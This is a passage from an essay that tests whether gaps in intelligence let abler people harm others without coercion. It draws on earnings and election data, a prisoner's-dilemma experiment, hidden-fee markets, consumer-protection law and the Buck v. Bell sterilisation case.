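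Keuschnigg and colleagues found the plateau by sorting men by pay and comparing the groups' average intelligence. Sorting men by intelligence and comparing their average earnings can give a differently shaped curve. When Terviö did this, average earnings rose with ability all the way up, and rose fastest at the top. The plateau therefore doesn't show that earnings stop rising with intelligence, since a few rich heirs with ordinary scores can lower the average ability of the richest group without making intelligence less profitable. The second premise depends on both whether intelligent people gain power and whether powerful people are intelligent, and in the Nordic records each is true only to a moderate degree. In Finland and Norway, men with very low scores hardly ever reached the top, while some men with high scores earned almost nothing.

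### Politicians

Swedish mayors have a different kind of power from money. Their municipalities spend about a quarter of national income, employ a fifth of the country's workers, and run the schools, child care and care for the elderly. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, compared army test scores for candidates, local councillors, mayors and members of parliament with those of the men they represented.

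Politicians were more intelligent on average than the population. Elected councillors scored higher than candidates who lost, mayors scored higher than councillors, and members of parliament scored highest. Mayors and members of parliament scored about as high as people in elite professions. Politicians also scored higher than their own brothers, so a privileged upbringing can't be the whole explanation. Their parents also had almost exactly the same spread of incomes and social classes as everyone else's.

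This makes intelligence look more useful for gaining office than Grace's remark about representatives suggests. But politicians, though level with elite professions, are still far from being the most intelligent people in Sweden, and voters can dismiss them. Intelligence evidently did not make a mayor's job safe, since the share of local governments run by left-wing parties rose from 31 per cent in 1991 to 73 per cent in 1998, then fell to 41 per cent in 2006.

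### A game in which nobody could force anyone

Unlike career records, an experiment can show how the same people would have fared in different company. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) gave 214 people in Heidelberg a standard reasoning test, with 30 minutes to complete 36 visual patterns. On a later day the same people played a game for money. High scorers and low scorers played separately in some sessions and together in others. The players didn't know how the researchers had formed the groups, and when asked afterwards, only one mentioned intelligence.

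The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and earned points as follows:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 48, partner 48 | You 12, partner 50 |
| **You defect** | You 50, partner 12 | You 25, partner 25 |

After every round, each pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing another round together. Otherwise the pair split up and each player met someone new, for up to 42 partnerships.

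Defecting earns more points in any single round, whatever the partner does, but it is usually a mistake over a whole partnership. With a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, a partnership lasts four rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. If one defects in the first round and the other responds by defecting from then on, the first player gets 50 points in that round, 2 more than by cooperating, but only 25 in each of the three further rounds expected. The total is 125 points, 67 fewer than if both had always cooperated.

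A cautious player might worry about meeting someone who defects from the start. A player who cooperates once with such a partner gets 12 points in that round instead of 25, and so loses 13. With a partner who will cooperate as long as the other player does, 67 points are at stake. If everyone is one of these two types, a player does better on average by cooperating first whenever more than about one partner in six is cooperative.

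Players could punish each other by defecting, but none had power over the rest. Everyone had the same two moves, nobody could take points already earned, and anyone who defected got at least 25 points in that round. Players got 12 points only if they cooperated and their partner defected.

#### What happened when the groups mixed

High and low scorers were about equally likely to cooperate in the first round, but their cooperation rates diverged as they gained experience. Groups of high scorers soon cooperated almost all the time, while groups of low scorers improved more slowly and never reached the same rate. Over the first 20 partnerships, the high-scoring groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often than the mixed groups and earned 2.5 points more per round, while the low-scoring groups cooperated about 22 percentage points less often and earned 5.6 points less. In later partnerships,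 the difference between high-scoring and mixed groups was no longer statistically significant, but the low-scoring groups remained just as far behind.

So the less intelligent players gained from being mixed with more intelligent ones, and the more intelligent players lost a little. The gains were larger than the losses, so mixing also raised average earnings. This is the opposite of what we would expect if an intelligence gap always hurt the less intelligent.

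Proto and colleagues favour the explanation that low scorers made more mistakes in carrying out their plans. For example, a player who intends to cooperate until the partner defects may lose track and defect for no reason. They estimate that low scorers made such mistakes about 7 per cent of the time when playing among themselves, compared with about 3 per cent for high scorers playing among themselves. If these mistakes were independent, about 45 per cent of four-round partnerships between two low scorers would contain at least one, compared with about 20 per cent between two high scorers. Each mistake can set off a run of retaliation. In the mixed groups, low scorers made fewer mistakes and defected less. Always defecting best fitted their play 13 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent when they played only with one another.

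An earlier experiment supports this account. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019), sorted groups played several games, and intelligence mattered most in those where a player could gain now but lose more later. A working-paper version from December 2017 compares the low scorers' errors with goal neglect, in which people can state a rule correctly but fail to follow it when it applies.

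#### Why the high scorers were harsher

In mixed groups, high scorers were less likely to return to cooperating after a partner defected against them than they were among other high scorers. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players gradually adopt whatever strategy earns the most. As mistakes become more common, patience with a partner who defects earns less, and harsher strategies spread through the group. If the model is right, noticing that partners in that room were less reliable was enough to make the high scorers less forgiving, even if they didn't dislike the low scorers or know who they were.

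Knowing who is less intelligent seems to make people cooperate less well, even when nobody is coerced. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. In the prisoner's dilemma, more intelligent players then trusted less intelligent partners less, and cooperation fell. In a second game, both players wanted to make matching choices but disagreed about which match was better, like a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different films. When the two matches differed only a little in value, the more intelligent players tried to get their own favourite, and the pair coordinated less well than when intelligence was hidden.

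The prisoner's dilemma in Heidelberg also gave clever players little reason to exploit others and few ways to do it. A player whose partner always cooperated could earn 50 points a round by defecting every time, instead of 48 by cooperating. Defecting would have cost the partner 36 points a round, but even a selfish player had little reason to do it for 2 extra points. Players also couldn't lie or hide terms in a contract. Selling a second-hand bicycle is different, because once the two sides have agreed to trade, every extra pound for the buyer comes from the seller. The experiment shows that people can benefit from dealing with more intelligent partners when both sides want nearly the same thing, but it didn't test what happens when their interests conflict more.

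### Are people too alike?

Even if the human evidence is sound, it covers only gaps between humans. Perhaps the most and least intelligent people are too similar in intelligence for the difference to be decisive. The third premise would then hold only for small gaps, so the conclusion would also have to be limited to small gaps.

Grace replies using chess's Elo ratings, in which the expected score of a player rated *d* points above an opponent is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. Grace puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, a ratio of 100,000 to one in expected score. She compares this with the difference between an amateur and someone who moves at random, which she puts at 400 to 2,800 points, based on guesses from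 an online chess forum. So the human range may be about as wide as the gap between random and amateur play. The history of computer chess also suggests that the human range is wide, since programs played at amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach the level of the world champion until 1997.

The chess comparison is good evidence against the view that all humans perform at nearly the same level. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because much of a grandmaster's lead comes from years of practice. It also compares the range of human play only with weaker play, while the worry about larger gaps concerns performance above the human range. Chess programs continued to improve after 1997.

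Chess may even be evidence against Grace's view. A lead of 2,000 rating points makes the result practically certain, so the gaps that already exist between humans are enough for total victory in a contest that depends only on skill. Beginners can live happily alongside grandmasters because hardly anything they care about depends on chess. If chess games decided who owned homes, grandmasters would own them all. The human evidence therefore suggests that ordinary life is not much like chess, because money, friends, reputation and luck also affect who wins, and people can refuse to play.

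### Who keeps the peace?

A clever man in Sweden who wanted to take his neighbour's house would have to overcome the courts and the police as well as the neighbour. The players in Heidelberg had similar protection, since a computer counted the points and no player could alter them. The most intelligent people may fail to rule the rest because somebody stops them. If so, the second premise is true but is little evidence of what intelligence does on its own.

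Given this objection, the evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that an intelligence gap doesn't bring catastrophe where someone else can enforce the rules against the more intelligent side. That should satisfy defenders of the coercion-only view, who hold that control of force is what matters. But it doesn't show that a gap is safe where the more intelligent side could take over the enforcement or escape it. Sweden has many judges and police officers, and they come from the same range of ability as the people they restrain. A brilliant swindler has to fool a series of people, some of whom may be nearly as brilliant and all of whom can share what they know.

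Courts do not always protect the less intelligent, either. The US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to forcibly sterilise a woman after officials judged her to have low intelligence.

### Who rises and who loses

The argument from human inequality is also narrower than it may appear. Its conclusion is about catastrophe, while the gap view is only that a gap can do harm. A person could lose a little in every bargain, throughout their life, to people who never became rich or held office, and the Nordic records would show nothing unusual.

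Grace's earnings figures show how much people earned, but not whether anyone else was worse off as a result. Suppose two financial advisers with an IQ of 130 each earn $10,000 a year more than the average adviser. One finds savings that clients had overlooked, so the clients gain too. The other sells clients an expensive pension that they don't understand. Both advisers would look the same in a table of incomes.

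In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg found no sign in Swedish test scores that finance workers had become more talented, on average or at the top, even though their pay had surged. They conclude that these workers were capturing rising rents, which means pay beyond what their skills would earn elsewhere. Somebody bore the cost of that extra pay, but a widening gap in intelligence can't have produced it, because the finance workers had not become any cleverer.

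The bottom of the scale is a more natural place to look for harm. In the Finnish data, earnings drop very steeply among men with the lowest cognitive scores. More capable competitors may have displaced some of these men from jobs, while others may have found most jobs hard and would have earned little anywhere. To say that the gap harmed them, we would have to compare their lives with those they would have had in a world where nobody was more intelligent than they were, which would also have fewer good doctors and well-run firms. Low scorers in Heidelberg did worse when grouped only with other low scorers. Low pay is therefore weak evidence that more intelligent people are profiting at someone's expense. Better evidence would come from what people buy, what they think they are paying, and who receives the difference between that and the actual price.

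## Customers who misread prices: losing money without being forced

Many companies make part of their money from charges that customers don't think about until after they buy. A cheap printer needs expensive ink, and a free bank account charges a fee if the balance falls too low. Nobody has to buy the printer or open the account, so customers who lose money this way aren't coerced.

### A hotel with hidden extras

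*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows that competition can fail to stop such charges, even when rivals can advertise honest prices for free to try to win customers.

Their model has two kinds of customer. Sophisticated customers think about the extras before choosing a firm and assume that any hidden price is high. Myopic customers compare only the advertised prices. If every customer were sophisticated, a firm would gain nothing by hiding a price.

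Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the model with a hotel example, slightly altered here to show both kinds of guest. A room costs the hotel 100 to provide. Half the guests fail to foresee that they will spend 40 on parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. The other half foresee this and avoid the extras by taking a taxi and bringing their own phones, which costs them 10 in money and inconvenience. The hotel therefore collects an average of 20 per guest from extras. Competition forces hotels to pass this on to guests, so the price of a room falls to 100 − 20 = 80.

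| | Room | Extras | Cost of avoiding extras | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless guest, hotel that hides extras | 80 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| Careful guest, hotel that hides extras | 80 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Any guest, honest hotel | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Each room costs the hotel 100 to provide. Half the guests are careful and pay 80, and the other half are careless and pay 120, so the hotel only breaks even. The extra 20 from each careless guest covers the 20 that a careful guest saves.

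Suppose an honest hotel opens, charges 100 with everything included, and warns the public about its rivals' extras. A careless guest who ignores the warning compares 100 with 80 and books with the rival. If she understands the warning, she can still book the rival's room for 80, spend 10 on avoiding the extras, and pay 90 altogether. The warning saves her 30, but the honest hotel still doesn't get her booking. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The rival has no reason to warn her either, since it would lose the 40 she pays in extras, and it can't turn careful guests away because it can't tell who they are when they book.

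Let *a* be the share of careless guests, *P* the most a hotel can charge for extras, and *e* the cost of avoiding them. Competition sets the room price at 100 − *aP*. Hotels can go on hiding the extras only as long as *aP*, the discount on the room, is greater than *e*, so that careful guests still come out ahead. Here the discount is 20 and avoiding the extras costs 10. If avoiding them cost 25, a careful guest would pay 105 in all and would prefer the honest hotel. The trick can also fail if enough guests catch on. If fewer than a quarter of guests were careless, hotels could do no better than to post a price of 10 for the extras and 90 for the room, and everyone would pay 100.

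Real customers often overlook such costs. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3 per cent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although ink costs about ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. Customers do learn, and banks collect less in fees from them the longer they have held an account. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and companies think of new charges.

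The model is about attention more than intelligence. A brilliant guest who books in a hurry may overlook a charge that a less intelligent guest checks for after being surprised by it last year. An intelligence gap matters here only if less intelligent people overlook charges more often or take longer to learn about them, and we can't tell from the model whether they do.

### Who pays for credit-card rewards

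Reward credit cards have a similar structure to the hotel's prices. Cardholders get back a small part of what they spend as cash, points or air miles, while those who don't clear their balance pay interest. *Who Pays for Your Rewards?* (Agarwal, Presbitero and colleagues, 2022) used Federal Reserve records of about 238 million US cards in March 2019. It subtracted interest and fees from the rewards earned on each card, then compared reward cards with cards without rewards held by customers of the same bank who lived in the same postal area and had similar incomes and credit scores. A credit score is a number based largely on whether someone has paid past debts on time and how much of their available credit they use.

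| Credit score | Monthly result with a reward card, compared with a similar plain card |
|---|---|
| Below 660 | −$5.40 |
| 660 to 720 | −$6.80 |
| 720 to 780 | +$7.30 |
| Above 780 | +$16.00 |

People in the lowest group earned $1.80 more in rewards but paid $6.40 more in interest. Reward-card holders who came out behind paid $4.1 billion that month, while those who came out ahead received $1.3 billion (about $15 billion a year). So unlike in the hotel example, most of the losers' money went to the banks. The banks had to cover unpaid debts and other costs out of it.

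Income explains less of this than we might expect. In the top third by income, cardholders with scores below 660 lost almost $13 a month from having a reward card. Low-income cardholders lost less than $3 if their scores were equally bad, and gained almost $10 if they had the best scores.

But a credit score is an imperfect measure of intelligence, because someone whose score fell after they lost their job may understand the card perfectly well and have no money to pay it off. Agarwal and colleagues treat the score as a stand-in for financial sophistication, and have some evidence for this. When banks raised credit limits, people with high and low scores alike spent more on reward cards than on plain ones, but those with low scores let the extra spending turn into debt. Low scorers with several cards at one bank also tended to divide their repayments according to how much they owed on each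 card, instead of putting as much as possible towards the card with the highest interest rate. The repayment finding is the better evidence of a mistake, because people who are short of money have the most to gain from clearing their most expensive debt first.

### Test scores and expensive mistakes

Two other studies used actual tests of mental ability. *Cognitive Abilities and Household Financial Decision Making* (Agarwal and Mazumder, 2010) matched the test scores of US military veterans with their later credit records. One group of 480 had moved all their debt from an old credit card to a new one with a low introductory rate. New purchases on the new card carried a high rate, and the bank put repayments toward the low-rate debt first, so interest on the purchases kept mounting. Cardholders could avoid this by making new purchases only on the old card, which now had no debt.

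About a third of the group did this from the start, another third worked it out within six months, and the rest did not work it out in that time. Everyone who scored above the 70th percentile on the military test eventually found the solution, while most of those below the 50th did not. Math scores predicted who would succeed, but verbal scores didn't. Allowing for people's finances made almost no difference.

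The second group was 1,393 people who had borrowed against their homes. Some had misjudged what their home was worth, so the bank offered them a higher interest rate. They could have turned the loan down and applied again with the right figure. Those who went ahead paid an average of 2.69 percentage points more in interest, or about $1,345 a year on a $50,000 loan. Nobody above the 69th percentile made this mistake.

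The losses in the other study were smaller. In *IQ and Mutual Fund Choice* (2015), Grinblatt, Ikäheimo and colleagues compared Finnish men's army test scores with the fees they later paid on investment funds. The highest scorers paid at most 10 per cent less than the lowest, which would save up to €20 a year on €10,000 in a fund that charges 2 per cent. Some of the extra fees may have been worth paying, because low scorers were more likely to buy through bank branches, which charged more but gave advice. Yet high scorers chose cheaper funds even among similar ones from the same company.

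These results support the gap view, since less able customers lost more money even though nobody had threatened them. But both studies measured only the customers' ability, so we don't know how intelligent the bankers were. They may not have needed to be especially clever, because a contract that some customers misread will make money for the bank whoever works there.

### What estate agents get for their own homes

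Estate agents usually know much more about local house prices than their clients do, and they have a reason to use that knowledge against their clients' interests. Suppose an agent keeps 1.5 per cent of the sale price. If holding out for a better offer would raise the price of a $300,000 house by 3.7 per cent, the owner would gain $11,100 and the agent about $167, so the agent may prefer to tell the client to accept the first decent offer.

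In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) compared homes that real-estate agents sold for clients with homes that agents sold for themselves, where they kept the whole gain. After adjusting for observed differences between the homes, they found that the agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

Agents may own nicer homes, with new kitchens that don't show up in the sales data. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, tested this in Phoenix and Atlanta. They first found a similar premium of 3 to 4 per cent, but it faded once they accounted for the written description in each listing. The published version, by Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, reaches the same conclusion. But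 *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* reports that sellers with an estate agent's licence got about 1.6 per cent more than other sellers, and that their close relatives did about as well. The original 3.7 per cent is probably too high, and the true figure in some cities may be close to zero.

Whatever its size, this premium comes from information and incentives. A surgeon may be far more intelligent than the agent who sells her house and still not know what the house next door sold for.

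### Is overpaying a harm?

A careless guest who pays 120 for a weekend she values at 150 is still 30 better off than if she had stayed at home. The deal may exploit her anyway if the price is unfair. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer judged fairness by what a competitive market would have charged, but that test is hard to apply here because the hotels in the model compete fiercely and she still pays 120. The fair price is 100 if we imagine a market in which every guest knows all the prices, but 120 if we use the market she is actually in, where that is the going rate for a careless guest.

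John Locke had a similar test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). He thought merchants could charge the market rate for corn even in a town close to famine, but that it would be unjust to use a captain's distress to charge him £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. A hotel with hidden extras falls somewhere between the two, because it offers everyone the same prices but makes its money from the guests who misread them.

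A guest who values the weekend at only 110 books because she expects to pay 80, but she ends up paying 120 and would have been 10 better off at home. She is also worse off than she would have been with an honest hotel. Nobody threatened her, or lied to her as the buyer lied to the bicycle seller. Gabaix and Laibson think real customers make this mistake too, for example by buying a $50 printer without realising what it will cost to run. Cases like this show that the coercion-only view doesn't always hold.

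Some philosophers say that manipulation wrongs people even when they lose nothing by it, because it undermines their ability to decide for themselves. One influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) attributes to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence. This definition fits hidden charges well but has trouble with nagging and guilt trips, which people easily notice. A hotel that leads with the room price because guests will misread it isn't excused by the fact that every advertisement has to put some price first. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into one another, but a man still isn't entitled to shove his rival for a job out of the door.

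But a defender of the coercion-only view can accept all this, because a wrong that leaves nobody worse off isn't a harm. Vrousalis divides theories of exploitation into three kinds: those on which it is wrong because it damages someone's good, those on which it damages their dignity or rights, and those on which it damages their freedom. Only the first kind is directly about harm.

The defender's best reply is that customers can leave, so a hotel, unlike a robber, can take only what its guests will put up with. Gabaix and Laibson include this limit in their model. A guest facing an outrageous charge would complain, walk out or find some last-minute way to avoid it, which is why the extras in the example cost 40 and not 400. The measured losses are mostly small too, at $5 to $7 a month on a reward card, though the extra interest on a home loan was substantial.

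Being able to leave protects customers less when every hotel hides its extra charges, and people leave only if they notice that something is wrong. More than a third of the cardholders in Agarwal and Mazumder's study never changed what they were doing, even though their monthly statements showed the interest charges. Old people may find it even harder to notice a problem. *The Age of Reason* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2009) reports that about half of people in their eighties have dementia or a milder cognitive impairment. So the customers who lose most from a bad deal may also be the least likely to leave it.

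### Legal duties on the abler side

The law can protect less able customers without closing the gap in ability. A fiduciary duty requires people such as trustees and lawyers to put their client's interests ahead of their own. Grinblatt and colleagues cite *Jones v. Harris Associates*, a 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court accepted that courts can act against investment fund fees so excessive that they breach this duty. But the duty is hard to enforce when the client can't judge the advice. If an estate agent recommends taking the first offer, the owner may never find out that a better one would have come a week later.

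Undue influence is a ground for cancelling a gift or contract that someone obtained by abusing another person's trust. If an elderly man signs his house over to his solicitor, an English court may presume that the solicitor influenced him improperly. The solicitor then has to show that the man made up his own mind, usually by proving that the man had independent advice.

The doctrine of unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce extremely one-sided terms, especially if the weaker party had no real choice or couldn't understand them. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture*, a 1965 US case, a shop's obscure instalment contract kept a balance owing on every item a customer had bought until she had paid for all of them. When she fell behind, the shop tried to take back everything. The appeal court held that courts could refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts, and sent the case back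 to the lower court to decide whether this one was unconscionable. All three doctrines are more useful for large losses than small ones, since hardly anyone would go to court over a parking charge of 40.

Disclosure laws are meant to reach these smaller losses by making companies reveal their prices. The evidence on disclosure is mixed:

- Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which business students avoided funds with high fees only when the researchers made the fees explicit.
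- In the housing study that found a premium of 1.6 per cent, informative public records about properties narrowed the gap between licensed sellers and others.
- Agarwal and Mazumder's home-loan borrowers had seen the full list of rates as well as the one the bank was offering them, and some still took the bad loan.
- Most developed countries make funds disclose their fees, but Grinblatt and colleagues still found that high scorers paid less.

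None of this evidence compares the same customers before and after a disclosure law, so it doesn't show how much such a law achieves. But it suggests that disclosure helps people who have overlooked a number more than people who can't work out what the number means for them. Gabaix and Laibson are also doubtful about disclosure because, while a printer's running costs can go on the box as a price per page, a bank account has too many different fees for any single figure to sum up.

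Other rules restrict what the company can do, so they protect even customers who have never heard of them. Since the CARD Act of 2009, US card issuers have had to put any repayment above the minimum towards the debt with the highest interest rate. This removes much of the trap that over a third of Agarwal and Mazumder's cardholders stayed in. Singapore lets hotels add no more than 30 Singapore cents to the cost of an international phone call. Gabaix and Laibson warn that price caps like this one often backfire, and even a cap that works leaves some customers worse off. If hotels could make no profit on extras, the room in the example would cost 100. Careless guests would save 20, and careful guests would pay 10 more than they do now. Hotels would also have a reason to look for other things to charge for, and the regulator would have to find each new charge before capping it.

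## Buck v. Bell: coercion justified by a judgement of low intelligence

In 1924 Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old from Charlottesville, Virginia, was living in a state institution that she was not free to leave. The superintendent wanted to sterilise her because he judged her to have low intelligence, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court ruled that the institution could go ahead.

### A law written to survive in court

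Supporters of eugenics believed heredity caused much of the world's crime, poverty and low intelligence, and that governments could reduce all three by stopping some people from having children. Albert Priddy, who ran the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, acted on this belief before any law clearly allowed it. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, by the end of 1916 he had sterilised twenty women, saying he was treating pelvic disorders, and some did not immediately learn that they could no longer have children.

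One husband, George Mallory, sued Priddy over the operation on his wife. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) reproduces a badly spelled letter in which Mallory, who earned $75 a month, told Priddy that no law permitted what he had done to her and demanded his daughter back. Priddy replied that he would have Mallory arrested if he wrote again. A jury accepted that the operation had been medically necessary, but the courts released Mallory's family, and the trial judge reportedly warned Priddy to stop such operations until the law changed.

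Aubrey Strode, a former state senator and a friend of Priddy's, drafted the new law. Virginia was short of money in 1923, and the officials who ran its hospitals hoped that sterilised inmates could leave and support themselves. The act of March 1924 let superintendents sterilise inmates who were insane, "feeble-minded" or epileptic, if heredity made them likely to have "socially inadequate" children with the same condition. Inmates were entitled to a guardian, a hearing before the institution's board and an appeal to the courts. Strode included these steps because judges in other states had struck down laws without them.

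Priddy still wanted the courts to approve the law before he operated on anyone. The board authorised more than a dozen sterilisations, and he suspended all of them except Carrie Buck's.

### The evidence against Carrie Buck

Buck had lived with foster parents, the Dobbses, since she was about three. By her account, their nephew raped her in the summer of 1923, and she became pregnant. The Dobbses asked a court to commit her to an institution, and in January 1924 the court found her feeble-minded. The Dobbses kept her baby, Vivian, when Buck entered the colony in June. Buck's mother, Emma, was already an inmate there.

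To fit the law, Buck had to have low intelligence and be likely to pass it on, so Strode set out to show that all three generations were defective. He presented his evidence in November 1924:

- Priddy testified that Buck had a mental age of nine and that her mother's was nearly eight. In the official terms of the time this made them "morons", a grade above "imbeciles".
- Seven of the eleven witnesses had never met Buck or would not give an opinion on her mind. A nurse remembered her mainly for writing notes to boys at school.
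- Harry Laughlin, a well-known eugenicist, gave an expert opinion without examining her. He relied on a description that Priddy had posted to him.
- A social worker said that Vivian, then seven months old, was "not quite a normal baby". The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* reports that she had earlier said several times that she could find nothing wrong with the child. She changed her mind two weeks before the trial, after comparing Vivian with another baby.

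Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, called no witnesses. He had grown up on the farm next to Strode's and had sat on the colony's board, where he approved Priddy's requests to sterilise inmates. The colony paid him more than $1,000 for the case. In December 1925, after Buck had lost in Virginia's highest court, he and Strode together told the board that the case was "in admirable shape to go to the court of last resort". Lombardo concludes that Whitehead meant to lose, and it is hard to read the board's minutes any other way.

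A lawyer who wanted to win could have used Buck's school records. She had reached the sixth grade after five years at school, and in her next-to-last year a teacher described her lessons and behaviour as "very good". Her daughter Vivian later made the honour roll at school and died of an infectious disease at eight. Buck married twice, sang in a church choir and read a great deal. Lombardo interviewed her a month before her death in 1983 and found her lucid. Undark's *In the Letters of an ‘Imbecile,’ the Sham, and Shame, of Eugenics* (2017) treats her letters as further evidence against the label.

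### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The court ruled against Buck by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinion, which takes up only a few paragraphs in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (May 2, 1927)*. He first argued that Virginia had given Buck due process, because she had received notice, a guardian, a hearing and her appeals.

Holmes then asked whether a state could ever order such an operation. The Virginia courts had found that Buck would probably have inadequate children and that sterilisation would benefit both her and society. Holmes saw no legal ground for rejecting these findings, and thought that, if true, they justified the order. He argued that since the nation sometimes asks its best citizens to die for the public good, it can ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State". He also cited an earlier case that had upheld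 compulsory vaccination, though the penalty for refusal there was a five-dollar fine. He ended with the line "Three generations of imbeciles are enough."

Even Priddy had not called any of them an imbecile. More importantly, the whole argument depended on findings that nobody had seriously challenged, since Whitehead's brief conceded that Buck, his client, was feeble-minded. Buck formally had a defence under the procedure that Holmes praised as careful protection, but nobody involved wanted to defend her.

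The supposed benefit to Buck also depended on comparing sterilisation and release with long confinement, which the state itself imposed. According to the Virginia appeal ruling in Counsel Stack's *Buck v. Bell*, without the operation the colony would have to keep her for thirty years, until she could no longer have children. Compared with an ordinary life outside, she lost both her liberty and any chance of another child.

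Dr John Bell, Priddy's successor, sterilised her on 19 October 1927. He operated on her sister Doris three months later.

### How many people, and the law today

American states sterilised 8,515 people between 1907 and 1927, about 425 a year, and almost 28,000 in the decade after the ruling, about 2,800 a year. The Buck v. Bell Centennial Archive, which Lombardo is assembling, puts the total at more than 60,000 operations under the laws of more than thirty states. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* puts it at almost 70,000, about 20,000 of them in California. Virginia sterilised about 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972.

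The Supreme Court has never overturned *Buck v. Bell*. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942) it ruled out sterilisation as a punishment for crime, but Virginia had not presented its law as a punishment. Virginia repealed the law in 1974. When some of the people it had sterilised sued, a federal court held in 1981 that the operations had been legal, though officials might not always have followed the correct procedure. The state later agreed to look for survivors and offer them counselling and medical treatment, and its governor apologised in 2002. Virginia still permits compulsory sterilisation under strict conditions for reasons other than eugenics, as the University of Vermont notes.

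### What did the harm?

Defenders of the coercion-only view can easily explain this case. Without the state's power, Carrie Buck would have gone home, whatever Priddy thought of her mind. The gap in intelligence was at least partly invented, and an invented gap can't hurt anyone by itself. Priddy doesn't even seem to have needed the gap to justify operating. Before 1924 he justified his operations by diagnosing pelvic disease, and Lombardo argues that his real objection was to women who had sex outside marriage.

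But he sterilised relatively few women using the pelvic excuse. A colleague later put the number in those years at sixty, and said that Mallory's lawsuit had frightened every superintendent in the state into stopping. To operate on thousands, they needed a reason that legislators and judges would accept openly, and they found one in the belief that some people were too unintelligent to have children. Defenders of the gap view can fairly say that this belief removed the protection other Virginians had. Hume saw something similar in how Europeans treated American Indians.

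This doesn't quite fit the gap view, which is about harm without coercion. The harm in Buck v. Bell came through force, and it involved a belief about a gap in intelligence, which is different from an actual gap. The case does show that power and intelligence are hard to separate in practice. When people believe that one group is much less intelligent, they may give others power over it, even if those others are not especially clever. Intelligence and power can therefore become linked in ways other than conversion, in which intelligent people use their wits to gain power.

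Some of the thousands of people whom Virginia sterilised really did have low intelligence. Lombardo warns that showing that Buck's diagnosis was false does not excuse operating on those whom the law described accurately. These people lost as much as Buck did, and were probably less able to find a lawyer, follow a hearing or notice that their guardian was doing nothing for them. Robert Shelton, the colony's paid guardian for Buck, sometimes represented as many as twenty-five inmates at once. Their lower intelligence made these people easier to coerce, but it would have been harmless without the surgery.

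The case also weakens any claim that differences in human intelligence have never done great harm. The courts that should have protected less able people approved the harm, and Sweden, whose army records make differences in intelligence look fairly harmless, had sterilisation laws for about forty years. Buck v. Bell doesn't refute the argument that the most intelligent people neither rule nor destroy the rest, since Priddy was not a genius.

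### Would better evidence have justified it?

The most obvious fault in Holmes's argument is that Priddy's tests were inaccurate, but the economist Bryan Caplan thinks the argument would have been bad even with accurate tests. Writing on Econlib, he describes himself as an "IQ realist", someone who thinks that IQ tests measure intelligence well and predict success in school and work. He says that people who share this view are far more likely than others to favour extreme violations of human rights, and that he has heard them recommend forced sterilisation, exile and even murder for people with low scores.

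His evidence for this is thin. In a second Econlib post (2017), he explains that he named nobody because people say such things almost entirely off the record. About half the IQ realists who replied to him had heard similar remarks, and he infers that the views are unusually common in that group. But he had no figure for how often other people hear such remarks, and those who had heard them may have been more likely to reply.

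The second half of his case doesn't depend on who says what. If a man claims he may murder people because he is cleverer than they are, Caplan says, the sensible answer is that cleverness doesn't justify murder, even if he is cleverer. Jefferson's remark about Newton makes the same point. Caplan also answers the kind of argument Holmes used, that less intelligent people impose costs on everyone else. He says even someone who judges policies only by their results should reject a cure that does more damage than the problem, and should look first for cheap and humane ways to reduce the costs. Virginia's officials wanted to save money on institutions, and they could have saved some by not committing a girl who had done well at school.

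### Who sets the bar for competence?

Few people now defend what Bell did to Buck, but most accept overruling people in milder ways. If a man can't understand that he is signing away his house, it seems right to let someone stop him. In 1979 the philosopher Daniel Wikler questioned the reasoning behind this. If people of average intelligence may overrule people with mild intellectual disabilities because they would make better choices for them, gifted people could overrule average people for the same reason.

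The usual reply is that competence is a threshold. Anyone intelligent enough to manage the ordinary tasks of their society, such as renting a room or keeping a job, has as much right as a genius to run their own life. A racing driver may be far better than an ordinary motorist but can't take away the motorist's licence, because a licence requires only the ability to cope with the roads.

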